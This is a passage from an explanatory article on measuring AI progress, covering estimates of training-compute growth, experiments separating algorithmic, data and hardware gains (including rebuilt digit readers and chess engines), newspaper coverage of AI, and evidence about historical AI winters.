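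The errors are much larger when developers publish little. Epoch AI labels its best estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, others to within 10, and the most speculative to within 31. Its estimate for GPT-4, $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, is in the most speculative group because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The true number could be from $7 \times 10^{23}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{26}$.

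When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the argument would be circular.

### Three eras

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates of the training compute of 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. After dropping a few systems with unusually low compute, they fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. To allow for errors in the estimates, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples, multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2.

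| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022, without the largest | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| September 2015–2022, large-scale only | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

Before 2010, training compute grew at close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers with steady budgets would have produced roughly this trend just by buying newer computers. But the trend is estimated from only 19 systems over 58 years. Over that period, training compute would have grown about 14-million-fold with a doubling time of 29 months, or two-trillion-fold with a doubling time of 17 months.

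OpenAI found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and concluded that AI winters had little effect on it. There are too few data points to conclude much. A six-year winter would contain about two of the 19 systems that Sevilla and colleagues later used, so a pause in growth could easily go unnoticed.

The evidence for a change of pace around 2010 is much stronger, although the exact date is less well supported. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 over the more usual 2012 because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips, and because speech-recognition laboratories turned to deep learning between 2009 and 2012. The choice hardly affects the estimated doubling time, which, with all the systems included, is 5.6 months counting from 2010 and 5.7 months counting from 2012. Compute does not jump at either date, so the series can't be used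 to determine whether the breakthrough in computer vision came in 2011 or 2012.

The third era is the least certain. It begins with AlphaGo in late 2015, when large companies started to spend far more on single projects than the earlier trend implied. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other thresholds gave similar doubling times, between 10 and 12 months, but the researchers say they are "not confident in the distinction" between large-scale systems and the rest.

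Later estimates give more reason to doubt that there was a clean break in 2015. Epoch AI's list gives $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations for training the first version of AlphaGo, but SNM-skip, a little-known language model, had already reached $3.0 \times 10^{20}$ in December 2014. The largest runs may have started to pull away from the rest before AlphaGo.

### The 3.4-month estimate

Before the 2022 study, the best-known figure came from OpenAI, which had reported in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace, compute grows more than elevenfold in a year, compared with about fourfold with a doubling time of 5.7 months. OpenAI's analysis covered 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero in late 2017. Training compute increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

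When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the same years, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2), so the two datasets roughly agree. For December 2017 to February 2022 they got 4.5 months. The whole period from AlexNet to 2022 gives 5.7 months, which is slower than either part because the first trend line ends near $10^{21}$ operations and the second starts near $5 \times 10^{19}$, about 20 times lower. A few enormous game-playing projects had pulled up the end of the first line, and most of the systems that followed were smaller. Sevilla and colleagues therefore prefer to treat the largest systems as a separate group.

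The same projects can also make growth look as if it slowed sharply. In a 2021 analysis cited by Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

Both the very fast estimate and the very slow one depend heavily on the figure for AlphaGo Zero, which has changed. Epoch AI now lists the program at $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about 1,400 times AlexNet's total. Based on those two systems alone, the doubling time rises from 3.3 months with the earlier 300,000-fold increase to 5.8 months with the 1,400-fold one. The new figure also means that GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the apparent stall disappears.

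The most likely reason for the lower figure is that it counts only the computing used to update the network's weights. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games against itself, and playing them took far more computing than the updates did. If training compute includes everything used to train a system, those games should count, which would favour the older figure. This choice of definition also matters for current language models, which generate many attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning before their weights change.

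### Growth up to 2026

On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, based on Epoch AI's database. That is a doubling every 5.7 months, the same as in the 2022 study, although the database has grown to 1,102 notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown slightly faster, at fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months.

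The estimate for GPT-6 Astra in the table below comes from Our World in Data, and the others come from Epoch AI. The last column is calculated from these estimates. Every model listed after AlexNet had the largest known training run when it came out.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ | – |
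| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 5.7-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 4.5-fold |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ | 4.3-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.9-fold |

The record has grown much more slowly since early 2025 than the fivefold trend would suggest. Such a recent change would barely affect a trend fitted to several years of data. But Sevilla and colleagues warn that growth rates based on single records are unreliable. An error of a factor of 3 in either of the last two estimates would substantially change the rate, and a larger run may have gone unreported.

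OpenAI's own models do show a break. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each main GPT release had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released six months before GPT-5, used $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and that GPT-5 used fewer. Yet GPT-5 was about a year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5 on the capability scale. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on huge amounts of text. GPT-6 Astra came close to the size that the old pattern had predicted for GPT-5.

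Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The product of the two, 5.2-fold a year, is close to the measured growth rate. Training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, accounting for about a third of the increase in scale since 2018. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be poor value, and the trend to reach that limit around 2027. Compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

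### Famous systems and missing figures

Systems usually enter these datasets because they became well known. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it set a new best result on a recognised benchmark, gathered more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost more than a million dollars to develop. The cost rule selects directly for high compute. Cheap experiments are under-represented, and those from the 1960s are harder to find than recent ones.

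Leaving out systems trained with little compute affects the level of the trend more than its slope. If such systems were missing equally from every period, adding them would lower the whole line without changing the doubling time. If more of the missing systems were recent, adding them would make growth since the 1950s look slower. Notable models and frontier language models show similar growth rates, which is some reassurance about the period since 2010, but no comparable check exists for the 19 early systems.

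Secrecy is a bigger problem for recent years. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. Costa found no figure for any of the closed models from 2026 in the audit's sample. The missing runs may not be the largest ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations. That is at most about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, even though Anthropic's models compete for first place on capability. Filling in the missing figures could therefore lower the recent trend as easily as raise it.

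Estimates of training compute normally cover the final training run but not the experiments that led to it. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Compute used after training has mattered more since reasoning models arrived. Using more compute for their intermediate steps can raise their scores with no change in training compute. For example, the compute that OpenAI's model used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem would not appear in its training figure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity behind it grew 2.6-fold.

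## Separating better methods from faster computers and more data

Researchers found better methods and collected more data during the same decades in which training compute grew, so the compute record alone can't show how much each contributed. One way to separate their effects is to rebuild an old system and change the methods, data and compute one at a time.

### Rebuilding the 1989 digit reader

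In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's ZIP-code network from the 1989 paper that described it. The original digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 16 × 16 and randomly drew training and test sets of the same size as those LeCun's team had used. He also had to guess details the paper left out, such as the exact wiring between two of the layers. The rebuilt network misread 82 of the test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

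Karpathy then varied the methods and the amount of data. The table gives the number of mistakes on the 2,007 test digits.

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Modern methods alone cut the mistakes by 61%, and seven times as much data alone cut them by 34%. If each had the same proportional effect with or without the other, the two together would leave $82 \times 0.39 \times 0.66 \approx 21$ mistakes. The actual number was 24, and a count this small can easily vary by five by chance. But the extra data removed 28 mistakes under the old methods and only 8 under the modern ones, so the share of progress attributed to data depends on whether one adds the data or the methods first.

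The modern methods were a series of small changes, and not all of them helped. A different formula for measuring errors during training raised the error count from 82 to 87. AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, brought it down to 72. Shifting the training pictures by up to a pixel, so that the network saw more variety, brought it to 43. Karpathy got to 32 mainly with dropout, which switches off some units at random during training. Shifting and dropout both stop a network from memorising a small training set, which is probably why extra data helped less afterwards.

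Training took three days in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, a speed-up of roughly 3,000 times. The table doesn't show this speed-up, but the other improvements relied on it. The modern methods needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. With 50,000 digits and 100 passes through them, the old network processed 5 million examples instead of 168,000, which would have taken the 1989 workstation about three months.

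### Old and new chess programs

Chess suits this kind of test well because many old programs still run and Elo ratings put them on one scale. A chess program looks ahead by trying moves, replies to those moves, and so on. If it considers $b$ moves at each step, looking $d$ steps ahead means examining about $b^d$ positions. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and that alpha-beta search cuts $b$ to about 6 by skipping lines that can't affect the choice of move. Later methods reduce the number of positions further by searching unpromising moves less deeply.

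A smaller $b$ also makes faster hardware more useful. With $b = 6$, a computer 1,000 times faster can look about four steps further ahead. If better methods reduced $b$ to 2, the same speedup would let it look about ten steps further.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* simulated running a new program, Stockfish 8, on old hardware by repeatedly halving the number of positions it could examine per move. At 17.5 million positions, its rating was 3302. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points, while the twelfth lowered it by 335, to 1903. Stockfish matched Kasparov's level at about the speed of a 1997 home computer. The programs actually available didn't reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so better methods could have brought the date forward by about nine years.

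*Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier version of the Stockfish test, reports that Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips in 1997. It estimated that a 1994 home computer would have been enough. The date moved to 1997 when the tester replaced general figures for processor speed with measurements of how fast old machines ran Stockfish. Even the later date is approximate, because matching old machines to years can be wrong by a factor of a few.

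A match on slow hardware gave a similar result. In *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*, Petersen ran Stockfish 12 on a 45 MHz processor against the Tasc R30, an old dedicated chess computer. Stockfish scored 41.5 out of 42, for a rating of 2867 against the R30's 2350. That 517-point gap predicts a score of only about 40, so the ratings may understate the difference.

The opposite test is to run an old program on new hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one. Over the same eight years, good home processors became about eight times faster, which added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which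 tend to exaggerate differences.

The post attributes 30–50% of progress to hardware, based on dividing 189 by each of those two gaps. This is probably too high, because the gaps compare the versions at equal computing power and so leave out the gain from hardware. Total progress would be closer to the hardware gain plus each gap, which puts hardware's share at 23–33%.

The author later tested a longer span with Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s with a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a modern server, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest, which implies a rating of about 2689 for Rebel. New hardware thus added 274 points, and Stockfish was still 941 points ahead (± 63), so hardware accounts for about 23% of the total gap. In a comment on *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the author concluded that no fixed percentage is right for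 hardware's share, because extra computing adds fewer and fewer points and the share due to methods grows with the time span.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose questions prompted some of these tests, pointed out that whether methods or hardware mattered more also depends on the level of play. Modern methods would have allowed a team to win the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, so by that standard hardware improved more. But old programs can't realistically reach today's level of play however fast the computer is, so methods matter more there.

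Games with unequal thinking time support Christiano's second point. In the forum discussion *The future of computer chess*, syzygy (2025) describes a match in which Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having 1,000 times as much time. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, the former leading program Houdini also lost to Stockfish 18, with 15 minutes against Stockfish's 9 seconds.

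### Compute-equivalent gain

The factor of 32 for Stockfish is an example of a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the computing needed for the same performance. For AI systems that learn, the usual measure is training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function. If the old method with compute $C$ performs as well as the new method with compute

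$$\frac{C}{f(C)},$$

then $f(C)$ is the gain. A new method that needs $10^{20}$ operations to match what the old one did with $10^{21}$ has a gain of 10 at that scale. The gain may be different at another scale, which is why the definition uses a function instead of a single number.

Gundlach and colleagues cite two historical estimates. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means the compute needed halved about every 15 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, estimated that training became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023.

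The 22,000-fold figure comes from a statistical analysis of hundreds of published models. The analysis assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one date. Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories with more compute may also have better methods, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

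### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the rule that turns a unit's total into its output) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a better way of marking the order of words gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing the schedule that sets the size of training steps gave less than 1.05-fold. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range.

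Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7-fold. But the researchers measured a gain of only 7.9-fold when they compared a complete LSTM with a complete modern Transformer. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time can therefore exaggerate what each part contributed.

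Other published research suggests further gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (in which only part of the network processes each word), 3-fold from better datasets, and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the measured gain gives only about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Much of the missing factor seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

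$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1.9 is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly more compute reduces the rest. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a Transformer similar to the 2017 original. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

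$$C^{\,0.089/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.33},$$

where $C$ is the Transformer's training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the advantage. The researchers had measured the 7.9-fold gain at about $10^{15}$ operations, whereas a large training run in 2023 used about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. Over that range, the advantage grows about 200-fold.

The current version of the paper gives these gains at the 2023 scale:

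| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between network size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The second row refers to a change in how developers used additional compute. Developers following a 2020 rule used most of it to train larger networks, while a 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla, led them to use more of it for training on more text.

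The total of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 study's 22,000-fold, but the annual rates over 11 years are close, at about 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold.

The LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ operations, so the total depends on extending the curves by about five powers of ten. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held to the measured results at $10^{16}$ operations. That range includes the 2024 estimate. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but very little time on scaling up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

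Other research that Gundlach and colleagues cite is divided on whether Transformers gain more from scale than other designs. Droppo and Elibol found that they do for speech models, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference between designs in translation. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale over the small range tested, but its size at the frontier is much less certain.

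### Why the starting system matters

If a method's advantage grows with scale, there is no single rate of progress in methods, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same method, each trained with more compute than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows exponentially, by about 63% a year, because larger training runs increase the Transformer's advantage. Their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold, so the measured progress is 0% a year.

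Researchers therefore need to state both the old system and the scale when they give an estimate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade at $10^{16}$ operations, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. A laboratory with a small budget would have gained more from new chips than from new methods, while one training the largest models would have gained far more from the methods.

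### Better methods or better data?

Estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually include improvements in training data, because a better dataset also reduces the compute needed for a given score. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data accounts for most of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and to synthetic text that other models write for particular tasks. Millidge thinks methods have recently begun to matter more again, for example through reinforcement learning, but that even reinforcement learning depended partly on better data, because models had to be good enough to earn some rewards before they could learn from them.

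In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With $10^{19}$ training operations, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, but changing both together gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain was also smaller than the product. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because a model effect plus a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The two effects can be mostly independent in the scores even though the compute-equivalent gains don't multiply.

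The 12-fold figure depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, scored much worse than those trained on the older collection of web pages from 2019, probably because that material helps little on the tests. The balance could also change with scale. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from more mixed data. They also argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, and small experiments would miss most of that benefit.

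Some apparent gains from data also depend on compute that isn't counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, which looks like a gain of more than 30-fold, but the usual way of counting leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

### How fast do methods and data improve?

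Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate recent progress. They assumed that a model's capability $C_m$ depends on its training compute $F$ according to

$$C_m = k \ln F + b,$$

where $k$ is the benefit of more compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same generation share methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ each year.

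The range around that estimate is 1-fold to 50-fold, mainly because $k$ is so uncertain. Llama 2 gives $k = 0.20$ and a gain of about 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives $k = 0.12$ and about 20-fold. A lower $k$ raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the growth in capability, and each remaining unit of capability is equivalent to more compute. Each generation had only four models. The formula also assumes that $k$ never changes, but the LSTM experiments suggest that a new method can change how much a model gains from compute.

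The table shows annual gains from these studies. The first figure and the range for Gundlach and colleagues are calculated from the totals above.

| Source | Period or systems | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8–2.6 |
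| The 2024 language-model study | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Recent frontier models | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for current progress | 10-fold | 2–50 |

The ranges aren't directly comparable. Patel and Han's narrow range covers only the noise in their experiment, while Epoch AI's range is Ho's personal 80% interval. The estimates also differ partly because Ho's guess includes post-training improvements, which Patel and Han did not test. Ho also doubts that new designs alone could explain a 10-fold gain each year. At that pace, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be almost a million-fold, although the two have broadly similar designs.

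Comparing two models released close together can give an implausible rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, training efficiency would improve $5^{12}$-fold, or 244 million-fold, in a year. A comparison over a longer period gives a more believable rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on the knowledge test MMLU. Epoch AI converts that difference to an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

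*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that seem to agree more closely, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every six to eight months. One comes from the 2024 study, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is inferred from prices after allowing for cheaper hardware. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three similar measurements would be.

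The spread in estimates of efficiency progress matters for forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computers or human researchers. Research kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations overall, but in 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

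## Counting attention: newspapers, memberships and citations

Estimates of computing power and efficiency reveal nothing about how much people cared about AI. To measure that, researchers turn to newspapers, membership lists and the references in academic papers. The usual method is to choose a collection of texts, search it for mentions of AI, label each mention (as hopeful or worried, for example), and divide the number of relevant articles by the total for the same year:

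$$\text{share}_t = \frac{\text{relevant articles in year } t}{\text{all articles in year } t}.$$

Dividing the number of AI articles by the total matters because newspapers publish more articles in some years than in others. If a newspaper publishes 50 AI articles out of 100,000 one year and 75 out of 150,000 the next, the count has risen by half but the share is still 0.05%.

### Thirty years of one newspaper

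In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) applied this method to more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism about AI's future on five-point scales, and marked specific hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare or humans losing control. Fast and Horvitz then counted the articles with at least one paragraph whose average relevance was above 3.

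AI's share of coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period. The rise began about three years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, so that result can't have started it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews several studies that date the start of the rise later, to around 2014–2016. A curve that keeps getting steeper has no obvious starting point, which may explain part of the difference.

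The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, so the estimates of how much coverage AI received are more reliable than the estimates of its tone.

For the specific hopes and concerns, Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers needed to mark a paragraph for it to count. They tested the options by checking every paragraph that at least one worker had marked as about military uses of AI. Precision is the share of counted paragraphs that were actually about military uses, and recall is the share of paragraphs actually about military uses that were counted.

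| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Requiring two of the three workers to agree removes every false label but loses 41% of the real mentions. Fast and Horvitz accepted one vote because some concerns were rare, with only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years. One vote has perfect recall only because nobody looked for paragraphs that all three workers had missed. If the military example is typical, about a fifth of the labels are wrong, so the levels are less reliable than the trends. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled after the 1980s, and a steady error rate would not produce a rise like that.

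One newspaper can't show what the public thought, or even what other newspapers printed. As a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labels and ran it on posts from the online forum Reddit, where worry about losing control of AI rose in a similar way between 2010 and 2015. But Reddit's users aren't typical of the public. Other studies provide little independent confirmation. Ryazanov and colleagues note that six of the most comprehensive studies of AI coverage, including Fast and Horvitz's, rely mainly on the New York Times. A single reporter can also affect the results. In one sample of 3,098 articles from four outlets, Cade Metz wrote more than 200.

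The record is much thinner before 1986. Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts for those years, and just 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977. A search for AI therefore misses the newspaper's 1958 story about the perceptron.

### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles from 18 popular news sites without paywalls, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The number of articles mentioning AI rose from 132 to 842 a month, about 6.4-fold, although the abstract gives the rise as tenfold. These are counts rather than shares of all articles. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true rise could be smaller.

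Search results need a lot of cleaning. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news sources from four regions for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles. Only 8,924, fewer than one in five, were mainly about AI. Many of the others mentioned it in passing, and some matched only because of names such as "Air India".

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) provides a longer series, based on Wall Street Journal articles that contained at least one word from a list of AI terms and one from a list of risk terms. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, rising most sharply after 2022. An article can contain both kinds of word without discussing the risks of AI, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

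Coverage has also had shorter cycles. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages and found an initial surge followed by steadier attention. In a collection of 20,581 headlines, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found peaks in October 2024 and January 2025, then a gradual decline. Anyone studying only a few months of coverage could easily mistake one of these peaks for a lasting change.

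Tone is hard to interpret without a comparison. Piper and Pearman used language models to label articles as negative, neutral or positive. In North America, 33.1% of AI articles were negative, more than twice the share in the other regions. The comparison articles came from the same search but weren't mainly about AI, and in North America 40.8% of them were negative. North American news was therefore more negative in general, but somewhat less so when it covered AI. Fast and Horvitz had no such comparison, so their result can't show whether the New York Times was more optimistic about AI than about other subjects.

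*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counted mentions of AI in company annual reports. The share of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. The response to ChatGPT appears about a year later in this series than in newspapers because annual reports cover the previous year.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Histories of AI often describe two AI winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. In the usual account of the first, the Lighthill report, a critical 1973 review for the British government's science funders, caused a loss of funding that spread to other countries. The historian Thomas Haigh tested this account in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society for computer scientists, and its AI group was called SIGART.

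SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what should have been its worst years, it had 3,500. Membership grew by about 19% a year before the report and about 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the rise wasn't just due to more people working with computers. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART. Calculated from these figures, the share in 1969 was at most about one in forty.

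Haigh's second source was Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in books. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, and then grew steadily through the 1970s.

These figures are strong evidence that interest in AI did not collapse in the 1970s, but much weaker evidence about funding. The American defence agency ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. In 1973 Congress barred it from funding research without a direct military purpose. Any loss of funding would have affected those laboratories most, and Haigh points out that their researchers and graduates were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. Their accounts of a few laboratories' bad years could have come to be accepted as the history of the whole field.

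Joining a society is also much cheaper than running a laboratory, and some SIGART members worked in other fields and only followed AI. Haigh doesn't give funding figures over time, and an American society's membership can't show what happened in Britain. If an AI winter requires a broad fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s don't qualify, but the evidence doesn't rule out severe cuts at leading laboratories.

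### The fall after 1986

The evidence for the later winter is much better. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*), Haigh traces the term to a 1984 conference panel. There, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that some people were calling the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter, in which military projects would fail, start-ups would close and funding would dry up. Much of this happened by the end of the decade, as the market for expert systems collapsed.

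The conference figures below come from Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, also by Haigh.

| Measure | 1970s | After the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Society or conference | SIGART membership nearly tripled, 1973–1978 | Conference attendance fell from 1986 to about 1999 |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | Rose steadily | Fell to under a third of its peak by 2010 |
| New York Times | Too few mentions to measure | Fell to a low in 1995 |
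| Funding | Leading laboratories lost some support | Grants and investment became harder to get |

All the measures fell in the second period, but they reached their low points many years apart. Mentions in books were still falling in 2010, when newspaper coverage was already rising and training compute had begun to grow faster. The end of the winter could be dated to the mid-1990s or the 2010s, depending on the measure.

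Changes in vocabulary exaggerate the fall. In McDermott's worst case, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". During the 1990s, companies sold systems much like expert systems as "business logic". Neural-network researchers preferred the term "machine learning". By the 2010s their main conference, which began in 1987, was much larger than the American AI association's meeting.

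But renaming can't explain the closed start-ups or the drop in conference attendance, so the fall was real, though uneven. American and British universities kept teaching AI, and in 1991 the ACM's model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for all computer science students. In South Korea, publications and funding for AI rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Papers that wait for recognition

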